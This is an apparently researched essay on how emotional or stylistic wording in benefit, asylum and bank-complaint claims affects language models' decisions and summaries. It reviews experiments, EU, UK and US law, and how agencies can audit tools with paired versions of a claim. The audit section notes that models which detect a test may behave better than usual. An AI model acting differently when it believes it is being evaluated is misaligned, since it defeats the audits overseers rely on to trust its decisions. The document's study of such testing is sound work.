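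Models also judged urgency less well when they took part in the conversation than when they only read it. This is a concern for agencies that plan to have a chatbot both take down claims and rank them. In another part of the benchmark, models discussed personal quarrels with one of the people involved. They tended to favour that person, and were more sympathetic to them at the other party's expense when they defended their own conduct. The person's style changed the tone of the replies more than the final verdict. This bias could affect a complaints service if only one side of a dispute talks to its chatbot.

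A label such as "tends to overstate symptoms" is already a judgement about honesty, so it could affect credibility decisions in an office that also decides claims.

### One complaint in 36 styles

*Same Facts, Different Remedy* tested whether models' decisions on bank complaints changed when the wording changed but the facts were meant to stay the same. Two language models each rewrote 1,000 American complaints in 36 styles, which suggested writers of different ages, home areas, education and social standing. Three systems then chose between no action, a non-monetary remedy and money. The systems were GPT-4o-mini (2024), GPT-5-mini (2025) and Jev, which gives a probability for each option instead of writing an answer.

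The experiment varied the social style of complaints, including politeness, but not emotion. Complaints written in the style of older, better educated or better-off people got slightly more, but no group's rate of monetary awards differed from its counterpart's by more than 0.5 percentage points. Yet two versions of the same complaint received different decisions about money 2.6% to 6.3% of the time, depending on the system.

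Those percentages look small partly because the systems seldom awarded money. GPT-4o-mini awarded it to 8.6% of versions, and two versions of a complaint got different decisions 3.8% of the time. In half of those disagreements the first version wins and the second loses. So when one version wins money, the chance that another version would have lost is

(3.8% ÷ 2) ÷ 8.6% ≈ 22%.

GPT-5-mini awarded money to 11.4% of versions and gave inconsistent decisions 6.3% of the time. At those rates, a customer who won compensation would have had about a 28% chance of being refused if they had written in another style.

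Little of this had to do with the social group that a style suggested. In Jev's case, consistent effects of style explained about 1.6% of the variation between versions of a complaint. About 47% depended on which of the two models had done the rewriting, and another 39% mostly on chance features of the particular rewrite. The order of the options and randomness made up the remaining 12%. When GPT-4o-mini decided the same texts again on a later day, it chose the same remedy for only 97.2% of them.

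The rewriting might have changed some facts. Two other language models checked a sample for this. One flagged a change that could affect the remedy in 3.3% of versions, and the other in 11.7%. The instability remained when the flagged versions were left out. In that sample, GPT-4o-mini gave different answers about money in 4.7% of the remaining pairs, compared with 5.0% of all pairs.

All three systems responded far more to facts than to style. The researcher had one version of a complaint rewritten to add a documented bank error and a financial loss, and another rewritten to make the problem the customer's own mistake. The outcomes for these two versions differed by at least 49 times the largest gap between styles. Wording therefore matters most to claimants whose evidence leaves the outcome open, and awkward prose should do little harm to those with strong evidence.

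In the audit, GPT-4o-mini's small gaps by education and social standing were mainly associated with vocabulary, grammar and politeness, which have no bearing on what a bank owes. An angry complaint might therefore do worse than a courteous one, but the audit did not test anger, and a blunt letter from someone with little schooling is different from a furious one.

### Why the results differ

The simplest explanation is that tone can change only close decisions. Suppose emotional wording adds a small, fixed amount to a model's leaning towards approval, say 0.2 on the log-odds scale that DWP's message tool uses. If the facts alone give a 1% chance of approval, the wording raises it to 1.2%. It raises a 99% chance to 99.2%, but a 50% chance to 55%. The same susceptibility would therefore be easy to see in a borderline loan case but almost invisible in one with a clear threshold.

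Chun and Elkins tested three cases without a clear right answer, and the emotional story raised favourable decisions by 2.3 points on average. The rise was 8.2 points in one of them, a student appeal that depended on whether "substantial progress" had occurred. Neither result was statistically reliable, and the margin of error for the student appeal ran from −1.5 to +17.9. These findings are still the best direct hint that the reassuring result on fixed rules does not carry over to cases that require judgement.

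The researchers also measured different things. Chun and Elkins mainly report an average shift, in which changes that favor some applicants cancel out changes that hurt others. Gourabathina and colleagues report accuracy, which falls whether a changed answer gives a patient too much care or too little. On the complaints, GPT-4o-mini produced gaps of less than half a point between groups but gave different monetary decisions to 3.8% of pairs, so an agency that saw only the group figures would conclude that it had no problem.

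Some of the edits changed the content of the text as well as its emotion. A defendant's statement adds a defence or an admission, and a reason for needing money adds blame. Even "really" may carry medical information, which would explain why the physicians changed their answers too. A changed answer is therefore not always a mistake, but it is harder to justify in a credibility decision, where emotion carries little information about truth.

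Differences between models explain less of the mixed results than one might expect. Sympathy for a war crimes defendant did not sway GPT-4o, but its accuracy fell 10 points when patients wrote more emphatically. Llama 3.3 70B shifted by less than one point on the fixed rules and lost 3 to 5 points on the steady medical cases, though the two measures are not strictly comparable. Newer models may be steadier, but the recent ones Wu tested still moved in opposite directions after the same statements.

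### What no experiment has tested

Nobody appears to have tested whether a model's judgement of a claimant's credibility changes when the same account is tearful, flat or angry. In the lie-detection experiments, models judged whether statements were true, but the emotion in the statements was not varied. The experiments on emotion and style varied the wording, but the models made judgements about loans, urgency, blame or remedies. JuryBench comes closest because its jurors had to decide how far to trust a defendant, though a defendant wants to escape punishment rather than gain protection, as a claimant does.

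Models learn from text that people wrote, and people tend to find a distressed woman more credible than a composed one, so a model could have picked up the same preference. But developers also train models to follow instructions, and in the loan cases that was enough to make them disregard a hardship story. An instruction to judge credibility gives no threshold to follow, so this training gives less reason to expect a model to disregard emotion in credibility decisions, where a learned preference matters most.

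The wording researchers have tested is also milder or odder than what claimants write. The emphatic medical messages contain a few extra intensifiers but no rage or despair. No experiment compared a numb account of an atrocity with a distressed one, although officials are most likely to misread flat writing. Lukk kept every appeal grateful, even though research on public attitudes to welfare finds that people favour claimants who seem thankful. It remains unknown how a model would divide money between a grateful claimant and an angry one.

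Most of the cases were invented and almost all the work was in English, whereas an asylum interview has usually passed through an interpreter and a disability claim may arrive as scanned handwriting. Few experiments compared people and models on the same cases. Gourabathina and colleagues did, but they did not study doctors working with a model's advice, which would be closer to how DWP and the Home Office use software.

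The Home Office uses GPT-4o to summarise asylum interviews, not to judge them, and none of these experiments examined summaries. But a tool that dropped medical recommendations because a patient wrote "some difficulty" might also shorten a claimant's hesitant account of her brother's arrest, or keep every sentence of a more vivid one. An officer comparing the two summaries would then see much less detail in the hesitant claimant's story.

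## Whose emotion is in a written claim?

The tone of a written claim is often not the claimant's own, though anyone who judges her by it assumes that it is. By the time an official reads her account of a frightening night, an interpreter may have chosen the English words, an interviewer may have typed them up, a lawyer or chatbot may have written a statement, and software may have condensed the file. Each step can add fear that she never put into words or remove fear that she did.

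Suppose the woman whose brother was taken by soldiers describes the moment it happened. These invented versions show what could become of her words.

| Stage | Wording |
|---|---|
| Claimant, in her own language | "They took him. My legs went." |
| Interpreter | "They took him and I fell down." |
| Interview record | "Brother taken. Applicant fell down." |
| Lawyer's statement | "I was so terrified when they took my brother that I collapsed." |
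| Software summary | "The claimant states that soldiers took her brother and that she collapsed." |

The lawyer's word for fear is the only one, and it is probably accurate. But an officer who finds the statement moving or the summary cold is reacting to the lawyer's or the software's wording. The officer may also ask why the claimant "fell down" in one document and "collapsed" in another, when she used neither word.

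### Interpreters and interview records

Interpreters work quickly, and they may remove hesitations, soften an insult or pick a milder word. The linguist Susan Berk-Seligson tested a similar change for *The Bilingual Courtroom* (1990), her study of interpreting in American courts. Mock jurors listened to recordings of a witness testifying in Spanish through an interpreter, who kept the witness's polite forms of address in one English version and left them out in the other. Jurors who heard the polite version found the witness more convincing and trustworthy. The experiment tested politeness rather than fear, but it shows that listeners judge a witness by a tone that the interpreter controls.

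There is less direct evidence from asylum interviews. *A review of psycho-legal issues in credibility assessments of asylum claims*, which covers 21 studies of claims based on religion, warns that changes made by interpreters can strongly affect whether officials believe a claimant. But only one of those studies analysed interview transcripts, so the review cannot show how often this happens.

Written decisions can hide other people's part in a refugee's account. In *Telling stories?*, Smith-Khan (2017) examined 27 Australian decisions on asylum appeals and the official guidance on credibility. She argues that applicants, interpreters, advisers and decision-makers produce the account together, and that the decision-maker writes the final version. Yet the guidance refers to "the applicant's account", many of the decisions barely mention the interpreter, and some do not make clear whether the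 applicant spoke English. When applicants attributed vagueness or inconsistency in their account to someone else's part in it, they mostly failed to persuade the tribunal.

### What lawyers add

Lawyers change a client's account on purpose, because their job is to get the client believed. *The Intelligible Asylum Seeker* (Eastwood, 2026) describes how lawyers at an American legal aid organisation did this. Eastwood worked there full time for eight weeks as an unpaid intern in early 2025, preparing forms and evidence, reading case files and listening to the lawyers discuss their cases.

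Judges usually explain credibility in terms of consistency, and the lawyers took great care to keep their clients' accounts consistent. One file had a note questioning whether a client could be said to have "witnessed" an assassination. But Eastwood argues that the lawyers also built what she calls affective credibility. Consistency persuades a judge that the applicant isn't lying, while affective credibility persuades the judge that she is the kind of person who wouldn't lie. They did this by turning a complicated life into a story told in order, with a trustworthy protagonist, a plainly bad antagonist, and a happy ending the judge could supply by granting asylum.

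A lawyer can help the judge understand a case without inventing anything, by putting events in order and explaining why a client went back to a dangerous town. But the judge then learns less about the client from the feeling in the statement, because it partly reflects the lawyer's skill. An applicant without a lawyer may tell an equally true story that jumps between years and has no obvious villain.

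Eastwood's evidence is stronger on what lawyers think will persuade judges than on what actually persuades them. She studied one office and attended only preliminary hearings before one judge, where applicants do not testify in detail and the judge does not decide the claim.

### Chatbots and a million complaints

A claimant without a lawyer can now ask a chatbot for help with drafting. The best evidence on the effects of this help comes from American consumer finance. Shin, Kim and Shin (2026), in *The adoption and efficacy of large language models*, analysed 1,134,512 complaints about banks and other financial firms that people sent to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a regulator, between March 2015 and March 2024.

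The researchers ran the complaints through a program that scores how likely a text is to be AI-written, and counted only those scoring at least 99%. Almost none reached that score before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, which suggests the threshold produced few false alarms. By March 2024, 9.8% of complaints reached it. The true share written with AI help was probably higher, since a chatbot's draft that someone had reworked might score below 99%.

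Firms gave relief, in money or otherwise, for 49.3% of the AI-written complaints and 39.9% of those that scored 5% or less. People who use a chatbot may differ from other customers or have different kinds of complaint, so the gap alone does not show that the chatbot helped. To address this, Shin and colleagues used two features of the complainant's postal area that make chatbot use more likely but should not otherwise affect a firm's answer. These were the share of homes with internet access and the share of residents who speak a language other than English at home. They estimated that AI drafting raised the chance of relief by 6.9 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of 4.9 to 8.9, or about one extra success for every 14 or 15 complaints.

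The estimate assumes that neither feature affects relief in some other way. In 624,588 complaints from before ChatGPT, neither predicted whether the customer got relief, which supports the assumption but cannot prove it.

Three online experiments with 1,010 people tested the effect of wording more directly. For the first two, ChatGPT edited 20 real complaints to make them clearer, more coherent or more professional without changing the facts. Participants acted as complaint handlers and rated how likely they would be to offer money, from 1 to 7. They rated the edited complaints 0.31 points higher than the originals. People who had worked in finance gave them an extra 0.32 points. In the third experiment, which matched the two versions for length, the gain fell to 0.17 points.

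In an earlier pilot, participants rated complaints that had won money about 0.5 points higher than those that had not. The gains from editing in the first two experiments were more than half as large as that difference.

None of the edits was meant to add emotion. When the researchers asked 212 people which features of a complaint they would most want to improve, clarity, coherence and professionalism ranked highest. A chatbot may therefore remove signs of distress as easily as add them. Asked to make "I can't cope and there's no food in the house" sound professional, it might write "I am currently experiencing financial hardship". That wording could suit a bank, but DWP's message tool might no longer flag it. But a chatbot would also correct misspellings that could stop the tool from flagging a message.

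There seems to be no comparable count of AI-written asylum statements or benefit claims.

### The summary the claimant never sees

Software can also rewrite an account after it reaches the office. The Home Office has a tool that summarises asylum interview transcripts, which can run to 50 pages or more. The department's evaluation of its 2024 pilot found that officers with the tool spent 23 minutes (32%) less reviewing a transcript than those without it. Checks on a sample of decisions found similar quality in both groups.

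That second result is less reassuring than it looks, because specialists checked every summary before the officers saw it and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete. Even then, 23% of users were not fully confident in the summaries, though only 26 people answered that survey. The summaries also gave no references to the transcript, so an officer who wanted to check a sentence had to search the transcript for its source.

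The evaluation covered time, cost, decision quality, unintended consequences, whether the tool gave officers the information they needed, and how officers felt about the tool. It did not measure what happened to expressions of fear or distress, and nobody appears to have published such a measurement since. Removing these expressions might protect claimants whose accounts show little emotion, but only if the tool removed emotion evenly from every account.

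On 20 April 2026, when an MP asked about error rates, the Home Office minister Alex Norris cited the pilot's figures and said the tool was not yet in operational use. Full use began that month. Open Rights Group wants the tool suspended, but its investigation, *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published in October, draws on ministers' answers and letters and on replies to freedom of information requests.

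Those sources suggest that the summaries got worse or the checks got stricter. Between April and July, Home Office experts checked 203 summaries, about 0.3% of the estimated 70,000 cases processed in that time. Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* (2026) reports that 22% failed a first assessment and that 30 of the 56 examined at a second stage also failed. The comparison with the pilot's 9% is uncertain because it is unclear what the experts counted as a failure. If the 203 were a random sample, the true failure rate at the first check would be between about 16% and 28%, or roughly 11,500 to 19,500 of the 70,000 cases. Unlike in the pilot, most of the bad summaries were not removed before officers could use them.

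The checks are also poorly suited to catching lost emotion. Illingworth (2026) reports in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* that the experts' marking form scores the omission of important facts, but an omission cannot make a summary fail. A summary that dropped "she could not speak for several minutes" would presumably pass. Illingworth also notes that claimants may correct the record of their interview but never see the summary. They can therefore challenge a mistake by the interpreter or typist but not one by the software, and the Home Office does not tell them that it has used software.

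The Home Office requires officers to read all the evidence, and told Parliament that its quality checks cover whether they considered every document submitted in support of a claim. Open Rights Group objects that officers do not have to check the summary against the transcript. Both can be true, and an officer may follow the rule but read the transcript with the summary already in mind. Officers in the pilot said that the summaries did not influence their decisions, but also that the summaries oriented them to the basis of the claim. According to the review of religious claims, first impressions can survive contrary evidence.

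Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026) relays a WIRED report that the independent borders inspector has asked Open Rights Group for more information as it chooses what to inspect next year. The Home Office told WIRED that it regularly monitors the tools and will publish updated evaluations.

### When distress costs nothing to write

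Emotional wording can be useful in triage as long as people in danger write that way much more often than others. Drafting help weakens that link. Suppose an office receives 1,000 letters, 100 of them from people in urgent need. Without any help, 70% of those in urgent need and 10% of the others write in distressed language, a likelihood ratio of 7. Now suppose that a share c of each group starts using a chatbot that makes every letter sound distressed. The ratio becomes

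(0.7 × (1 − c) + c) ÷ (0.1 × (1 − c) + c).

If half use it, the ratio falls to about 1.5, and the chance that a distressed letter comes from someone in urgent need drops from 44% to 15%. If nine in ten use it, the ratio falls to less than 1.1.

A flat letter remains as informative as before. In this example, it is three times as common among people who are not in urgent need as among people who are, and this ratio stays the same however many people use the chatbot, because only those without its help still write flatly. As chatbot use spreads, a distressed letter stops helping anyone's claim much, but a flat letter still counts against the remaining claimants just as heavily.

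People whose letters sound flat also wait longer when others use chatbots. Before chatbots, 160 of the 1,000 letters sounded distressed. If staff read 100 letters a day and took those first, they would reach the flat ones on the second day. When half the writers use a chatbot, 580 letters sound distressed, and staff would reach the flat ones on the sixth day. A woman with no phone could be among those waiting.

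An office that visibly answers distressed letters first gives claimants a reason to ask a chatbot to make their letters sound desperate. Many people would not ask for this, and chatbots do not make every letter sound desperate.

Shin and colleagues argue the opposite, that chatbots act as an "equalizer". Early chatbot use was highest in areas where many residents speak another language at home, although by 2024 it had spread more evenly. Their analysis also suggests that, other things being equal, the people who used chatbots were those who would otherwise have been less likely to get relief. A free drafting tool may give someone who knows what a bank did wrong, but cannot explain it in good English, some of the help a lawyer or an educated friend would have given.

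This argument is strong where an institution judges each claim on its own facts. A bank that wrongly charged two customers owes both of them a refund, and a clearer letter from one does not reduce the other's refund. The argument is much weaker for a queue or a fixed fund, where one person gains only if someone else loses. The same study found that people in areas with less internet access were less likely to use chatbots, so the help does not reach everyone who needs it. The small gaps between social groups in *Same Facts, Different Remedy* suggest that polished writing may also matter less where software decides.

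Chatbots can also do harm. The British consumer group Which? tested their advice and found that some of it could have left a customer in breach of contract. For an asylum claimant, the greater danger is probably that a chatbot adds a detail she never gave. If it writes that the soldiers shouted, and she says at interview that they were silent, the officer can cite the contradiction, and she has to explain a sentence she may not have been able to read.

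An office that discounted claims that look machine-written could also discount claims that people wrote themselves. When Shin and colleagues lowered their detector's threshold to 80% or 70%, it flagged more complaints that no chatbot could have written. Even a correct flag would show only who chose the words, not whether the events happened, and the office would mark down many claimants who had used a chatbot because they struggled to write in English.

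## What does the law allow when software infers emotion from a claim?

The law allows most emotion-reading tools a public body might want to use, on conditions that depend partly on how the software detects emotion. The European Union has the most detailed rules. They are strict about faces and voices but cover emotion in written words only indirectly, and the most demanding ones do not apply until December 2027. Britain and the US federal government have no comparable statute, so claimants there rely on data protection law, government policy and the courts.

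### The EU's definition

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, defines an emotion recognition system as one that detects or infers "emotions or intentions of natural persons on the basis of their biometric data". Biometric data includes facial expressions, voice, posture, gait and heartbeat. Unlike EU data protection law, the Act does not require biometric data to be capable of identifying anyone.

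Inferring emotion from text alone falls outside this definition. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* explain that software judging the tone of an article does not use biometric data, while software that infers emotion from the way someone types does. A program would therefore be an emotion recognition system if it inferred a claimant's distress from her typing in bursts, but not if it did so from her words "I can't cope."

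The Act also excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue. Some American judges used to watch whether disability claimants squirmed. Software that similarly estimated pain from a claimant's face would apparently not count as emotion recognition. It might count if it inferred that she was pretending, because the definition includes intentions. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* notes that the distinction is a fine one, since pain and tiredness produce expressions that people can mistake for emotions.

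### What the EU bans and what it calls high-risk

The AI Act bans software that infers emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. Lawmakers singled out these settings because employers and schools have power over workers and students. A benefits or asylum office has at least as much power over claimants, but the ban does not cover claimants. A call centre may not use voice software to track its employees' anger, but the Commission confirms that the ban does not extend to customers.

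Outside workplaces and schools, emotion recognition is "high-risk", which means that organisations may use it if they meet certain requirements. Several other uses on the Act's high-risk list matter to claimants, whether or not the software reads emotion:

- evaluating whether people are eligible for essential public benefits and services, or granting, reducing, revoking or reclaiming them;
- polygraphs and similar tools in law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control;
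- helping officials to examine asylum, visa and residence applications, including the reliability of evidence.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May, count voice-stress analysis and software that interprets tiny facial movements as tools similar to polygraphs. The border lie detector iBorderCtrl would therefore be high-risk today but not automatically illegal. A system stays on the high-risk list even if a person makes the final decision.

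Developers can claim an exemption for software that does only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, but not for software that profiles people, meaning it uses personal data to evaluate things like their health, reliability or behaviour. The table shows how the Act and the Commission's guidelines apply to some similar tools.

| Tool | Status under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Voice software that tracks call-centre workers' anger | Banned |
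| Voice software that tracks callers' anger | High-risk |
| Software that infers anger from the wording of letters | Not emotion recognition; high-risk only if its use is on the list |
| Software that gives border guards an indicator of a traveller's credibility | High-risk |
| Software that marks wording differences between two asylum statements | Exempt |
| Software that labels such differences as credibility concerns | High-risk |

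Developers of high-risk systems must manage risks, test accuracy, keep records and design the system so that people can oversee it. Public bodies must assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before using it, and tell people when it helps to make decisions about them. Anyone harmed by such a decision can ask for an explanation of the system's role in it.

None of these duties applies yet to the uses listed above. The high-risk rules for these uses were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law took effect on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, and moved the start to 2 December 2027. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives missing technical standards as one reason for the delay. Developers can follow such standards to show that they comply. The European standards bodies missed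 two deadlines and by October had published one standard, on quality management.

Two other parts of the Act already apply. The workplace and school ban started in February 2025. The transparency duties started on 2 August 2026 (Piñeiro, 2026, *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia para los proveedores*). They require anyone who uses an emotion recognition system to tell the people exposed to it that it is in use.

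### Decisions without a person

Data protection law applies whether or not software reads emotion. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally forbids organisations from making fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects. Such decisions are allowed if the person explicitly consents, if the decision is necessary for a contract, or if a law authorises it and protects the person's interests.

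Article 22 can apply even when an official signs the decision. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if whoever receives it relies on it heavily. If officers nearly always refused claimants with low credibility scores, the score could count as the decision.

Britain kept Article 22 after leaving the EU but has since loosened it. Since February 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has allowed organisations to make most significant decisions by software alone. They must tell the person, let them comment, and give them a way to contest the decision and have a human intervene. Restrictions remain much tighter for decisions that use sensitive data, such as information on health, religion, ethnic origin, political opinions and sexual orientation. Most disability claims contain such data,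 and so do most asylum claims, since refugee law protects people persecuted on such grounds.

These safeguards apply only if no person was meaningfully involved in the decision. If an officer spends a minute on each case and follows the software in 995 cases out of 1,000, few people would call that meaningful. But the Act sets no numerical threshold, so an office can count that minute as human involvement and not apply the safeguards. A claimant who never learns that the software produced a score can hardly challenge that.

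British government policy partly fills this gap. Since 2024, central government departments have had to publish a record of any algorithmic tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public or that deals with the public directly. DWP has published records of its journal and letter tools under this policy, and without them outsiders would know far less about what the tools miss. But the requirement is not statutory and has exemptions. Claimants also cannot learn from these records whether software read their own letters.

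### The United States

In the United States, federal agencies follow memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025. It treats AI as "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects someone's rights or safety, and it presumes that AI used to decide requests for critical federal benefits is high-impact. Agencies must test such systems before use, assess their impact, monitor them, train staff, and offer people a way to appeal. They had a year to comply. An agency's chief AI officer can waive these requirements in writing, and a claimant cannot easily enforce the memorandum in court because it is an instruction to agencies.

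State agencies run many benefit programmes, and the memorandum does not govern which software they choose. Since January 2026, Texas has required its agencies to tell people when they are interacting with an AI system. That rule would cover a chatbot, but perhaps not software that monitors a caller's conversation with a clerk.

The Constitution gives claimants more grounds for a challenge. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that a state must offer welfare recipients a hearing before it cuts off their payments. Where credibility is at issue, the court said, "written submissions are a wholly unsatisfactory basis for decision". In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), a federal court in Idaho found that the state had violated disabled people's right to due process by setting their care budgets with an unreliable formula. Neither case involved inferring emotion, but a claimant could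 use the same arguments against an untested credibility score.

### A voice analyser on a benefits helpline

Suppose a benefits office in an EU country buys software that marks callers as distressed or angry, so that staff can call the distressed ones back first. The office must already tell callers about the software. From December 2027 the system will be high-risk even if it has no influence on payments, because the European Commission's draft guidelines include even software that measures callers' satisfaction only for statistics. The guidelines also expect biometric systems of this kind to be assessed by an outside body, whereas developers of most other high-risk software assess their own.

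In Britain, the office would need a lawful reason to analyse the calls, and a stronger one if the results revealed something about callers' health. A central government department would probably have to publish a record too. But no British rule specific to emotion recognition would make the office prove that the software can recognise distress.

The EU rules leave a gap for software that reports how a caller speaks without naming an emotion. Detecting a raised voice is not emotion recognition unless the system infers an emotion from it. The Commission gives the example of police software that transcribes interviews and flags a higher tone or slower speech. It says the software is not a polygraph if the software draws no conclusion about truthfulness, though it might still be emotion recognition. An officer who sees "pitch rises here" beside an answer may draw her own conclusion about whether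 the answer is true.

An office could also transcribe its calls and look for distress in the transcripts. The transcripts would lose the caller's tone but keep words such as "I can't cope", and the office would probably no longer be using an emotion recognition system in the legal sense.

### A classifier that flags urgent letters

A program that scans letters for signs of danger, as DWP's does, is not an emotion recognition system because it analyses only text. It could still be high-risk in an EU country, depending on how staff use its flags. In the Commission's draft, software that assesses applications for income support and ranks them when resources are short is high-risk, because the ranking affects when people get help. Software that only identifies people who need preventive care is not high-risk unless someone uses its output to prioritise or limit access.

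Software that scans claimants' letters is probably high-risk under the Act if it decides which applications staff assess first, but probably not if it only sends a suicidal claimant's letter to a support team and leaves her claim alone. The Act classifies software as high-risk if it ranks emergency calls, but a letter to a benefits office is not an emergency call, even if it describes an emergency.

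Britain's rules on automated decisions give little help to someone whose letter the scanner missed. The software did not refuse her anything, so she has no decision to contest, and she is unlikely to know that a program passed over her letter. The American memorandum has a similar weakness, because an agency could argue that a flag is not a principal basis for any decision.

### A language model that scores an asylum statement

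EU law will treat a language model that rates how believable an asylum statement is as high-risk from December 2027. The Commission's examples of high-risk systems include software that assesses the plausibility of personal narratives and gives examiners credibility signals. Such software cannot normally use the exemption for preparatory tasks. The GDPR already limits how far an office may rely on the score.

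These rules do not forbid the model from scoring a tearful account higher than a flat one, but the Act requires developers to examine their data for biases that could harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination. A lower score for flat writing could be such a bias if it mostly affected people with PTSD or another disability, but the developer would have to think to check for it. The existing duty to tell people about emotion recognition does not apply because the software reads text, but it would apply if the model scored the claimant's voice.

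The Commission's draft exempts software that produces neutral summaries of asylum interviews, unless it adds things the applicant did not say, assesses her credibility or links her statements to the legal test. The draft does not explain whether a summary that omits her distress, or her hesitation before a painful answer, still counts as neutral. The developer is the first to judge whether the exemption applies.

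The AI Act does not govern the Home Office's summaries of British asylum interviews. Officers make the decisions, so British safeguards for automated decisions apply only if the officers' involvement stops being meaningful. In the United States, a federal agency that used a credibility score could argue that the score was only one factor and not a principal basis for the decision. American judges may already consider a claimant's demeanour, so a claimant would probably have to challenge the software's reliability rather than its use of emotion.

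### Should the rules cover written emotion?

The EU's own reasons for caution support treating written emotion like emotion in a face or voice. The Act's preamble warns that people express emotion differently across cultures and situations, and that one person's expression varies too. Writing varies in the same ways, and an interpreter, lawyer or chatbot may have chosen the words. The current definition also gives offices an incentive to turn speech into text, even though the claimant is just as dependent on the office and just as unable to see how the software judged her.

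Opponents of widening the definition of emotion recognition can point out that the Act already covers the most harmful uses under other provisions. A program that judges eligibility for benefits or the credibility of an asylum claim is high-risk whether it reads a face, a voice or a letter. A wider definition would mainly add programs with less at stake, such as those that sort customers' emails by tone. Language models take account of tone in almost everything they read, so it could be hard to say which of them the new definition left out.

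Extra duties also cost money, and an office might respond by dropping a tool that finds people in danger. Many critics think the Act is already too burdensome. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that it overregulates and places excessive demands on high-risk systems, and that the 2026 changes did little beyond allowing more time.

These objections are strong against a wider definition but weaker against a rule about use. Lawmakers could forbid offices to treat emotional display, spoken or written, as evidence of honesty, and require them to tell people when software sorts their letters by urgency. Such a rule would still let software flag suicide risk, and an honest office would lose little by following it, because the evidence that emotion reveals truthfulness is poor. The rule would be hard to enforce, though, because a language model that scores a statement gives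 no separate score for emotion that an inspector could check.

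## How can an agency test for emotional bias and limit it?

An agency can find out whether tone sways its software by giving it the same claim in several tones and comparing the results. This test, called a paired audit, works on any tool that turns text into a decision, a score or a summary. The agency does not need to see inside the tool, so it can audit software bought from a supplier. A paired audit can't show how many real emergencies a tool misses. To find that out, someone has to read a sample of the messages the tool did not flag.

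Few agencies seem to test for emotional bias or limit it. The city of Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, that it had never tested whether its welfare fraud model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately. France's social security agency, CNAF, said it had never audited its model for bias. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), which examines five years of decisions at a public employment agency, notes that there are few independent evaluations of the systems public bodies actually use.

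### Writing the versions

The agency starts with files it has already decided, including many close cases, because tone seldom changes the outcome of a clear one. For each file, someone writes four versions that differ only in tone. The four versions of the invented asylum claim might read like this.

| Tone | Wording |
|---|---|
| Distressed | "Soldiers took my brother in March, my own brother! I left nine days later. Please, I beg you to protect me." |
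| Flat | "Soldiers took my brother in March. I left nine days later. I am asking for protection." |
| Angry | "Soldiers took my brother in March. I left nine days later. What more do you people want before you protect me?" |
| Polite | "Soldiers took my brother in March. I left nine days later. I would be very grateful for your protection." |

The distressed version must not add that she still wakes up screaming, because that is a symptom and could rightly change the result of a disability or compensation claim. Where distress is part of the claim, every version has to report the same symptoms and differ only in how it reports them.

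The versions should also be about equally long. Shin, Han and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Emotional Context on Large Language Models' Endorsement*, asked six commercial models about risky plans, such as quitting an office job to write full time on a side income of $75 a month. The simulated user gave the facts in a single message, spread them over several messages, or spread them over several messages with added despair. Another model rated how strongly the answers encouraged the plan, from 0 to 100, and the average ratings were 12.2, 18.6 and 31.5, respectively. Comparing only the single message with the despairing conversation would put the effect of emotion at 19 points, but about 13 of those points came from emotion and the other 6 from either chance or the longer conversation. Despair raised the ratings for every model except Claude Opus 4.8.

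The same experiment shows why an agency should read the raw answers before trusting a reassuring result. At first, GPT-5.5 returned some empty answers and Gemini 3.1 Pro returned some truncated ones, and both models appeared unaffected by emotion. After the researchers fixed the fault and collected the answers again, emotion influenced both models.

### Checking the facts

People should check that the versions state the same facts, because software is unreliable at this. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Colin Priest had two language models check rewritten bank complaints for factual changes. Each caught at least 98% of the changes he made deliberately, but on accidental changes they agreed with each other only slightly more often than chance would predict. Human checkers should compare dates, amounts, names and who did what. They should also compare how certain the writer sounds, since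 "I think it was March" is a weaker claim than "it was March".

Experienced staff can provide a second check on a triage tool by judging the cases themselves. Gourabathina and colleagues did this with physicians, showing each physician only one version of any case. If the software's answers change between versions and the staff's don't, the software is probably at fault. This check doesn't work for credibility decisions, because tone sways people too. An officer and a program might both doubt the flat-toned version, and their agreement would look like evidence that the rewrite had changed the facts.

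The audit also needs cases in which the facts change. A tool that approved everyone would show no bias by tone, so the agency has to confirm that the tool responds to relevant facts, for example by altering a date so that it contradicts a document. Chun and Elkins ran such a check in their study of emotional stories. The models gave the right new answer 82.2% of the time overall and at least 97% of the time in the financial and medical cases, but only 44% and 55% of the time in two grade appeals that depended on paperwork. The study's finding that emotion has almost no effect is therefore weaker for those two appeals, where the models also often failed to respond to changed facts.

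Finally, the agency should submit each version separately and mix it in with ordinary claims, because models that detect a test may behave better than usual. It should also use the same format as for real claims, because the format can reverse a result. In Lukk's experiment on aid requests, models favoured ethnic minority claimants when they rated requests one at a time, but penalised some of the same groups when they ranked requests side by side. An agency that ranks its cases therefore has to audit the ranking.

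### A small example

Suppose an office uses 200 claims to audit a tool that either passes a claim or refers it for extra checks. The tool passes 132 of the flat versions (66%). The office compares each of the other versions with the flat one, and runs the flat version again to see how often the tool gives a different answer to the same input.

| Compared with the flat version | Only this version passed | Only the flat version passed | Average gap | Flip rate |
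|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distressed | 18 | 12 | +3 points | 15% |
| Angry | 4 | 20 | −8 points | 12% |
| Polite | 9 | 7 | +1 point | 8% |
| Flat, second run | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4% |

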